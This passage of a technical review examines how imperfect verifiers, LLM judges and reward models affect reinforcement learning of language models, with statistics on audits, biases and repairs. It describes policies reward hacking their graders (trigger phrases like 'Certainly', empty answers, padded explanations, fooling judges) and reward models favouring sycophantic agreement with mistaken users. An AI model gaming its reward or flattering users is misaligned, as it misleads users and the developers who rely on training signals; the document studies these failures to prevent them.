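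Cai and colleagues estimated ρ⁻ during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Across four policies, forward correction raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone. Accepting the answers that the small model approved gave worse results than the rules alone for three of the four policies.

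Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depend on the answer's format. They set the false negative rate at 5% for ordinary formats and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals, and the false positive rate at 20% for both. Uncorrected training lowered one model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for both kinds of format (0.75 and 0.35). Training with forward correction raised the average to 31.9%. In this test the grader always gave the same answer the same verdict, so sampling an answer again could not average out a mistake. This may explain why uncorrected training did so badly.

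Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the correction failed even when it used the true error rates, because the wrong entries in the answer key were mistakes the model itself often made. None of the studies they surveyed had tested either correction against a false positive that a policy can exploit.

### False positives that a policy can repeat

A verifier's average error rate can change completely once a policy learns to trigger an error. Suppose a policy answers 40% of questions correctly, and one answer in 100 opens with a phrase that the verifier always accepts. If the phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers, the false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99, which is nearly perfect. But answers with the phrase always get a reward of 1, while the others average about 0.4, so training makes the phrase more common. When every answer opens with it, the false positive rate is 100%,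 J is zero, and right and wrong answers get the same reward.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors like this in the verifier for a set of arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, random errors mostly delayed learning. A verifier that accepted any answer opening with "Certainly" made accuracy level off at 64.3%. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, presumably because solving the problem soon brought more reward.

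The loss of accuracy tracked the extra reward the trigger brought multiplied by how often the original policy produced the trigger. In the example above, these would be 0.6 and 0.01. A battery of prepared answers measures only the extra reward, because measuring the frequency requires samples from the policy. A low frequency may explain why no policy in Huang and colleagues' experiments exploited the verifier that accepted a fifth of gibberish answers.

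Chance also affects whether a policy finds a trigger. *AdvJudge-Zero*, another study in the survey, trained a policy on MATH problems ten times against the same judge. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the behavior was established within about 170 steps. If half of all runs collapse, one run without a collapse is weak evidence that the judge is sound, and even three in a row would happen one time in eight. Fine-tuning the judge to reject misleading tokens already discovered prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. It also cut average false positives per run from 655 to 42, although newly discovered tokens could still fool the repaired judges.

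Egashira and colleagues tried mixing in an accurate verifier. When they used it on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

Repeatable false negatives can also change how a policy behaves. When a verifier rejected answers in English, a policy learned to answer in Chinese. The answers could still be right, so the policy had avoided the verifier's flaw without giving up the task.

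### Persistent errors that a policy cannot spread

Some false positives recur during training without becoming more common. In a study of programming tasks with weak unit tests, the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. The amount of wrong code that earned rewards did not increase over 800 steps. This may be because a wrong program that passes one task's tests is seldom useful on another task.

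Wrong answer keys did more damage. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers from the model itself. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Each time a question with a wrong reference answer appears, the verifier rewards a mistake that the policy already tends to make.

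These results are compatible with Plesner and colleagues' claim that an imperfect verifier can be good enough, because they used random noise that changed each time a problem appeared. Training can often tolerate that kind of error at 20%. But the evidence doesn't justify accepting a verifier with a 20% error rate of unknown origin, because a 1% error rate can grow to 100%.

### One flaw shared by many questions

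Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, asked when training spreads a false positive and when it suppresses one. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The model could output only the 100 two-digit strings, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. This kept the number of mistakes it could make constant while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

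Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% and accuracy reached only 84.0%.

The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose the verifier accepts "37" on one problem. Rewarding it there tends to make "37" more likely on the other problems too, but the verifier rejects it on those 63, and each rejection pushes its probability down everywhere. If all 64 problems accept "37", nothing pushes it down. In a simplified version of the mathematics, sharing parameters makes a wrong answer more likely when

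u > V

where u is the share of problems on which the verifier accepts that wrong answer, and V is the share of all the policy's answers that pass. A wrong answer accepted on half the problems gains while the pass rate is 40% and loses once it reaches 70%. The verifier's overall false positive rate doesn't appear in the condition. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

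The simplified condition leaves out other effects of about the same size, so it can't predict where training ends. The 16% also averages ten very different runs. One ended at 56%, while the median was 11%, below the starting point. At a learning rate three times higher, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. It rose by 66 points in a version that used GRPO with sampled answers.

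Li and colleagues then compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted two wrong answers for each problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to that problem. One repair removed the shared answer and the other removed all the specific ones, so both eliminated the same number of mistakes. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, and removing the specific ones led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The training reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it would not have revealed the difference. Sharing parameters across problems explains little of the smaller gap, since a control policy with separate parameters for each problem still showed a gap of 6 points, but it probably explains most of the larger one.

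The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training, so extending the result to language models is speculative. The result does fit the other experiments. A blank answer or a stock opening can pass on nearly any question, and policies have collapsed into producing each of these. A weak unit test can usually be exploited on only one task, and that exploit did not spread.

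### Language models as the source of reward

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with judges that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the score fell to 0.652 by the end of training while the judge's reward rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the outcomes that should have passed, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. Each result comes from one run, and each judge graded a different policy's answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, the best score with the smaller judge was about 20 points lower than with real tests, a much larger drop than from inverting 20% of groups at random.

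Cai and colleagues trained four policies on mathematics with a small language model as the only source of reward. All four did worse than with rule-based rewards, and the score of one built on Llama 3.2 3B fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after.

Writing out its reasoning may make a judge harder to exploit, but the evidence is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges with and without reasoning on tasks that have no answer key, and uses another "gold" judge to score the trained policies. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge, but partly by producing answers that fooled it too. These policies reached an 89.6% win rate in the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that a language model also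 judges. A second judge is therefore a poor substitute for an independent measure of quality. In another study in the survey, nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

Planted biases offer a more direct test of the flaws a battery looks for. In one experiment with judges that score answers against a rubric (a list of criteria), policies exploited six of eight planted biases. This took between 68 and 478 steps, and took longer for biases that had less to do with the task. Someone who found all eight with a battery would have been right about the judge but would have overestimated the danger from the two that the policies never exploited.

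*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a judge's errors from faults in the rubric itself. On medical questions, a weak judge became less reliable as the policy trained. Of the criteria it newly marked as met, the share that the policy's answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained policy's on 78.4% of prompts, a problem that accurate grading can't prevent if the rubric leaves out what makes an answer good.

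### Predicting the damage from an audit

Researchers need to know the true reward of every answer to tell which measurements predict harm. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where the true reward can be computed. A set of rules allows or blocks a request to use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role and the destination. The policy model explains a decision by citing the features behind it. A program checks all 124,416 combinations of feature values to find exactly which features were sufficient for the decision, and it gives a lower score to explanations that cite too few or too many.

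The researchers then made seven kinds of degraded verifier. Before training, they ran each on prepared explanations with known scores. They measured its selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half, and whether its scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each verifier. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

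| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks for missing features but not surplus ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
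| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The selection error for the language model comes from a separate audit on the training rules.

The policy learned to pad its explanations when trained with the two verifiers that ignored surplus features. In one case it cited eight features when three had determined the decision. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because nearly every answer stated the decision correctly and earned full marks, which made all the advantages zero in 137 of the 150 steps. The verifiers that confused similar features or had a missing rule gave wrong scores but usually ranked explanations correctly, and did little harm.

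Arunkumar and colleagues summarize the results with

damage ≈ β × s × u

where damage is the true score lost relative to training with the exact verifier, s is the selection error and u is the share of steps with unequal rewards. The best fit for β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of about 2.3. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the expected loss is 0.22 for an optimistic verifier and 0.09 for a pessimistic one.

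The researchers fitted the formula after these runs, and its constants did not carry over to a second implementation, where the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The verifier that checked only for sufficient features did damage in all ten new runs, but the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

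A pessimistic verifier isn't necessarily safe either. When the verifier misread each feature 15% of the time, the policy ended below its starting score, about as badly off as it was with padding. With ten features, that error rate affects about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰), so it isn't comparable with inverting 15% of groups. Results from other experiments conflict on which kind of random error is worse. Arunkumar and colleagues cite one on GSM8K in which false negatives did more harm, while Gupta and Joshi cite one on programming in which false positives did.

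The language-model judge is the most useful case for anyone choosing what to measure. It gave the untrained policy's explanations a score of 0.884 when their true score was 0.731, and the researchers expected the policy to exploit the judge. In the audit, the judge made few ranking errors and scored the prepared explanations slightly too low, and training did no measurable harm. This was a single run, but it suggests that ranking errors matter more than inflated scores, as GRPO's use of relative rewards would imply.

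Overall accuracy is a rougher predictor. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy matter less, and even a large one can have little effect. The verifier xVerify is far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, but training with it added only 0.8 points. Resistance to attack can also mislead. One process reward model, which grades individual reasoning steps, withstood an automated search for inputs that would fool it, but a policy still exploited it.

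Auditing sampled answers worked better in the study of weak unit tests. Sixteen sampled programs per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code during training, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those false positives.

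## Deciding whether to use, repair or reject a grader

Three of the studies described so far tested the same open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2 below). A developer who had read only one of them could easily misjudge how biased the model is.

| Feature | Cue on the worse answer (Zhou and colleagues) | Checkable questions (Fein and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | Overturns 13.7% of correct verdicts | Agrees with a wrong user 30.8% of the time |
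| Length | Overturns 15.5% when the worse answer is longer | Padding the correct solution lowers accuracy by 7.5 points |
| Confidence | Overturns 6.3% when the worse answer is more assertive | On GSM8K, a hedged correct answer beats a blunt wrong one only 26.5% of the time |

The two sycophancy figures differ because the tests pose different problems. Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer more agreeable and left the user's request unchanged. Many of those requests probably contain no mistaken belief to endorse, so the cue is largely tone. That cue also competes with a difference in quality that both people and Gemini had recognized. Fein and colleagues put a wrong belief into the question itself and offered one-sentence answers, so the correct answer had little advantage besides being correct. Even within their test, the rate varied widely between question sets.

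AllenAI's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reward model scored 19.8% on the first test and 58.3% on the second. It looks more sycophantic than Skywork-V2 on both, but the evidence from checkable questions is much stronger. The gap there is 27.5 points, with a margin of error of about one point. On JudgeBiasBench the gap is 6.1 points, and the margin is about 6.5 points if we treat the two results as separate samples.

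The 13.7% figure supports the claim that an agreeable tone will reverse about one in seven of Skywork-V2's correct choices between ordinary answers of unequal quality. The 30.8% figure supports a warning about factual questions from users who have already stated a wrong answer. Neither figure is a general rate of sycophancy or predicts how often a trained policy will flatter people.

The two tests show opposite length biases in Skywork-V2. It sometimes gives a longer bad answer the higher score, but it also gives a correct solution a lower score when it is padded. A simple length penalty might reduce the first problem but would make the second worse.

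The confidence results are even harder to turn into a prediction. The 26.5% reflected a real weakness, but training on Skywork-V2 made the policy more confident only after an unrelated change to the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 600 steps, repeated with four random seeds. With the original reward, the policy's stated confidence and factual accuracy did not change. When a length penalty was added, average confidence rose, from 0.80 to 0.84 at the strongest penalty. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. The chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 would be guessing. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a policy penalized for length drops the hedges first.

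### Margins, false alarms and clean results

JudgeBiasBench has 295 sycophancy pairs, and Skywork-V2 was right on 84.4% of them before the cue was there. That leaves about 249 verdicts that the cue could overturn. The margin of error on 13.7% is then

1.96 × √(0.137 × 0.863 / 249) = 0.043

or about 4 points either way. The Wilson interval, which Zhou and colleagues use for their overall rates and which behaves better near zero, runs from 10.0% to 18.5%. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 1,350 pairs. None of this covers errors in the test itself, such as pairs that Gemini wrongly removed.

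A battery with many probes will also raise false alarms. If a grader has no biases and each of twelve independent probes has a 5% chance of flagging one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each probe (0.05 / 12, or about 0.4%), but this makes real biases easier to miss, and misses are already common. If twelve biases exist and each probe has an 80% chance of detecting its own, the chance of missing at least one is 93%. For screening, it makes more sense to keep the looser threshold and retest whatever it flags on new pairs, because checking a false alarm takes only an afternoon and a missed bias may waste a training run.

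Clean results need the most caution. A verifier that accepts none of 300 bogus answers may have a true error rate near 1%, because a verifier with that rate would accept none of them about 5% of the time. A training run with 1,600 prompts and 64 answers to each produces about 100,000 answers, and if they were all of the tested kind, a 1% error rate would mean about 1,000 wrong rewards. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials with no errors.

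The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 answers are eight variants for each of about 38 questions, and the verifier's mistakes on the same question correlate at 0.53, as in the measurement Gupta and Joshi cite. The standard correction for clustered samples then gives an effective sample size of about 300 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 64 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 5%.

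### How the use changes the bar

A bias distorts a ranking of models only if the models differ in the biased feature. Suppose two models are equally good, but one uses bold headings in 80% of its answers and the other in 20%. If a grader prefers the answer with headings 62% of the time when only one answer has them, the first model will win about 57% of comparisons. If both models used headings equally often, the bias would cancel out. A developer who wants to rank models can therefore tolerate a fairly large bias, provided that the models' answers are similar in the biased feature or the comparison matches them on it.

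Choosing which answers to train on requires a less biased grader, because the bias ends up in the data. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), reward models scored five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair. If one answer in ten has headings and the answers are otherwise equal, a grader that favors headings will pick a winner with headings for 41% of the prompts. But the bias enters the data only once, when the answers are chosen, and the developer can count the headings in the finished dataset before training on it.

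In best-of-N sampling, the acceptable amount of grader bias depends on N. If the grader always favors a feature that appears in one answer in 100, and nothing else separates the answers, that feature will appear in 15% of the selected answers when N is 16 and in 92% when N is 256. The same grader might therefore be fine for the smaller N and useless for the larger one. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy, so turning the selection off removes the problem.

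Long reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the policy can make the feature more common at every step. The worst flaw the policy can find therefore matters more than the average error rate.

General accuracy isn't enough to choose a grader for any of these uses. The most accurate grader that Shinoda and colleagues tested was a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored 96.6% on RewardBench. A Llama policy trained on its choices had a length-controlled win rate of 40.6%, compared with 41.9% when the same policy was trained on the choices of a repaired 2-billion-parameter model that scored 89.1%. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a more extreme case from an earlier study, in which training with the reward model that had the best RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

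### Flaws that should rule a grader out

The training experiments suggest that a policy will learn to exploit a grader's flaw when the flaw is systematic and affects many prompts, the policy can produce outputs that trigger it, and exploiting it earns more reward than doing the task. Any one of these conditions alone is seldom enough.

| Flaw | Systematic | Within the policy's reach | Shared across prompts | Pays better than the task |
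|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inversion of test results | No | No | No | No |
| Weak unit test on one task | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on that task |
| Bonus for triple spaces | In some topics | Rarely, since policies seldom write them | In part | Unknown |
| Verifier that passes blank answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verifier in the last row is unfit for training until someone fixes it, however accurate it is otherwise. If a unit test is weak, the developer should repair or drop the task, which takes much less work than replacing the grader. The bonus for triple spaces falls between these two cases. A developer could search a few thousand of the policy's answers for triple spaces and, if there are none, strip extra spaces before scoring as a precaution.

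A flaw can meet all four conditions and still do little harm. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, its models from GPT-5.1 onward mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The company traced part of the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality, where it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to such metaphors. The habit was hard to notice partly because a single mention is harmless and no standard evaluation got worse. The four conditions predict whether a flaw will spread, but how much it matters has to be judged separately. A verifier that rewards blank answers calls for a different response from a reward model that favors creature metaphors.

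### Checking the grader under optimization

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that scores on a battery's fixed prompts and answers (the audit distribution) can't distinguish a successful repair from one that only moves the problem elsewhere. It proposes four checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias. These checks are nearly as useful for a grader that hasn't been repaired.

The main check is to use the grader for best-of-N sampling or a short training run and measure true quality before and after. That measurement has to come from answer keys or people, because the grader's own scores can't show whether the grader is accurate.

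The same run should track features the repair did not target, with length, confidence and sycophancy as the suggested minimum. If quality rises and these features don't change, the repair probably worked. If quality falls and one of them changes, the policy has replaced one bias with another. If quality falls and none of them change, the repair went too far or removed something useful. Quality can also rise while one of these features changes, which looks like success but leaves a new problem for the next round.

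Developers should also report the scale of the scores. Many training methods weigh the score against a penalty for drifting from the original policy, and the best policy under that trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1 and β is 0.5. The better-scoring answer ends up with a probability of 88%. If a repair halves the gap, the figure is 73%, although the ranking hasn't changed and no accuracy test would show a difference. A repaired grader may therefore seem safer only because it pushes the policy less hard.

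The last check is to repeat the run with at least two starting policies from different model families. The same grader can do well with one policy and badly with another, because policies differ in which features they already produce. Two Qwen models wouldn't be enough, because Qwen's results with random rewards were so unusual.

Published repairs rarely meet this standard. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning, including the projection method of Fein and colleagues, and finds none that reports enough to certify success. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve report better quality after optimization but don't report how a stated list of other features changed. The remaining 13 don't measure quality after optimization. The length correction described earlier, which worked across prompts but not within them, lowered one reward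 model's GSM8K accuracy by 3.6 points under best-of-N sampling.

A short trial can still miss a slow collapse, so during a long run the grader also needs regular checks against an independent standard. The collapse that Huang and colleagues caught took about 450 iterations to appear, but in the *AdvJudge-Zero* runs a check every 200 steps would have come too late, so every 25 or 50 steps is more sensible. A sample of 200 accepted answers is large enough. If people regrade them and find 5% wrong, the margin of error is about 3 points, which is small enough to notice a jump to 15%. People or an answer key make a better standard than another model, because model judges tend to make the same mistakes.

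### Comparing the repairs

*BiasReducer* (September 2026) has the most supporting evidence of the recent repairs. Liu and colleagues prepare one edit to the reward model's final layer for each of seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They make each edit as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, the method ranks the features by how closely the scores follow each one and how much its edit would change the scores, then applies the edits for the highest-ranked features. It needs a sample of answers but no labels, and 100 examples led to the same choice of edits as the full set 89% of the time.

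Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard questions, by 18.0 on human choices that go against length and formatting, and by 6.9 on the style section of JudgeBiasBench. The better of two retraining methods gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on the same tests, though it beat the edits on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. The comparison somewhat favors the edits, because the method selected them using the benchmark's answers and, on JudgeBiasBench, selected them separately for each type of bias. A developer who doesn't know in advance which cue will appear would have a harder task.

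Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with one of the repaired models, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the outside judge.

| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Repaired reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
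| | Original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Repaired reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This comes close to the checks above, with two policy families and several features, but the features don't include confidence, which changed when *Reward Bias Substitution* penalized length. The fall in sycophancy is as ambiguous as the one Papadatos and Freedman reported, since the policies may simply agree less with everyone. The repaired model was built on Mistral-7B, which gained the most from editing on two of the three benchmarks, so other reward models may benefit less.

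Shinoda and colleagues (April 2026) changed the reward model while it was scoring. They measured how closely each neuron's activation followed five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. They then held the neurons that followed these features most closely at their median values, so their activations no longer varied between answers. This changed about 1.7% of the neurons in a 2-billion-parameter model and less than 0.1% in a 7-billion-parameter one.

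The repair changed scores on the bias tests only slightly. On RM-Bench's hard questions, the smaller model rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and the larger fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. A plain length penalty raised the larger model to 59.6% on the same questions, but lowered its score by six points on the easy ones, where the better answer is also the more polished. In all four combinations of policy and reward model, policies trained on the repaired models' choices did 0.4 to 4.4 points better in length-controlled comparisons. One combination got worse on both of the other measures, so Shinoda and colleagues are a little generous in describing these gains as free of trade-offs. The policies also wrote answers of about the same length as before, so it isn't clear that less bias explains the gains.

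| Repair | Best evidence for it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an activation direction (Fein and colleagues) | Closes most of the gap for length and hedging | Can't separate harmful from helpful agreement |
| Training on misleading wrong answers (Zhou and colleagues) | Cuts bias sensitivity from 31.2% to 9.3% | May only teach the model to mark the cues down |
| Editing the final layer (Liu and colleagues) | Less verbose policies of equal or better quality | Covers seven listed features |
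| Holding neurons at their medians (Shinoda and colleagues) | Better length-controlled win rates | Little change on the bias tests, and sycophancy untested |

Retraining can also lower a grader's score on some general tests. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues trained on misleading answers scored 56.6% on JudgeBench, a general test of judges, while one trained on ordinary pairs scored 60.6%. The model trained on misleading answers did slightly better on three other general tests.

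For a stylistic bias in a reward model with a linear final layer, editing that layer is the sensible first repair because it takes little compute and can be undone by restoring one set of weights. There is no good evidence that any of the four repairs reduces agreement with mistaken users. After any repair, the developer needs to rerun the whole battery, not just the failed probe, because a length test alone would have missed the overconfidence that the length penalty caused in a policy. The rerun needs new pairs, since the old ones may have guided the repair. The original and repaired graders should both judge these pairs so that the developer can compare them with McNemar's test.

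### What AI laboratories disclose

OpenAI's account of the goblins is useful because it connects a habit in released models with a particular reward. It also shows an audit that starts with the policy's behavior and works back to the grader. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes another test that examines the policy. The researchers use synthetic documents to make a model believe that its grader rewards something, such as one way of writing loops in code. If the model then writes loops that way, it may be chasing reward, or it may think that users want the same thing. To distinguish these explanations, the test makes the grader's supposed preference conflict with that of the user or OpenAI's leadership and records which one the model follows.

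A policy that sides with the user in such a test might do less damage with a flawed grader, but the test doesn't identify the grader's flaws. Neither account replaces feature-by-feature error rates for the reward models that a laboratory trains with. Scale AI's report on its office-task verifiers comes closer, since the company corrupted finished work and published how many of its own verifiers failed to detect the changes. There is little evidence that laboratories routinely publish such results for their main reward models, though they may run the tests without publishing them. For now, most of the detailed public figures come from outside researchers testing open models.

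### A worked decision

A hypothetical company building a tutoring assistant wants to use its reward model to filter example answers, pick the best of 16 answers for students, and train the assistant with reinforcement learning on about 100,000 sampled answers. All the numbers here, including the thresholds, are invented to illustrate the method. For filtering and best-of-16, the upper end of each probe's 95% interval must be below 10%. For reinforcement learning, it must be below 5%, except for probes that use answers with no content, where it must be below 0.1% because a policy could give such answers to any question.

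| Probe | Failures | Upper limit | Filtering and best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer but worse answer wins | 24 of 400 (6.0%) | 8.8% | Pass | Fail |
| Worse answer with an invented citation wins | 8 of 400 (2.0%) | 3.9% | Pass | Pass |
| Agrees with a mistaken student | 120 of 400 (30.0%) | 34.7% | Fail | Fail |
| Answer with no content beats a real one | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | Pass | Too few trials |

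The last row is the easiest to settle. A script generates 3,000 more empty answers, the reward model scores none of them above a real answer, and the limit falls below 0.1%.

The serious problem is the reward model's agreement with mistaken students. Only 2% of the prompts contain a student's wrong answer, so the flaw affects about 0.6% of all verdicts and would be easy to miss in an overall error rate. But correcting mistakes is much of a tutor's job, and on those prompts the reward would consistently favor leaving them uncorrected. The company tries editing the final layer to reduce agreement. On new questions, agreement with mistaken students falls to 14%, but agreement with correct students also falls, from 92% to 71%. The company drops this edit and sends every prompt with a stated answer to a verifier that has the answer key.

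Editing the reward model to correct for length works better. On 400 new pairs, the edited model scores the longer but worse answer higher 10 times, which puts the upper limit on that error rate at 4.5%. Results on the other probes hardly change. The model now passes every threshold on the prompts it still has to score.

The company then runs two short trials, starting from policies in different model families, and has teachers regrade 200 answers every 50 steps. In one trial, little changes. In the other, answers get 10% shorter and stated confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.79, while the share of correct answers stays the same. The company had decided beforehand that a rise in confidence of more than 0.05 without better accuracy would count as a failure. Best-of-16 selection from the same two policies raises confidence by only 0.01. The company therefore uses the reward model for filtering and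 best-of-16 selection, keeps the answer key for prompts where a student has stated an answer, and postpones reinforcement learning until a new version passes both trials.
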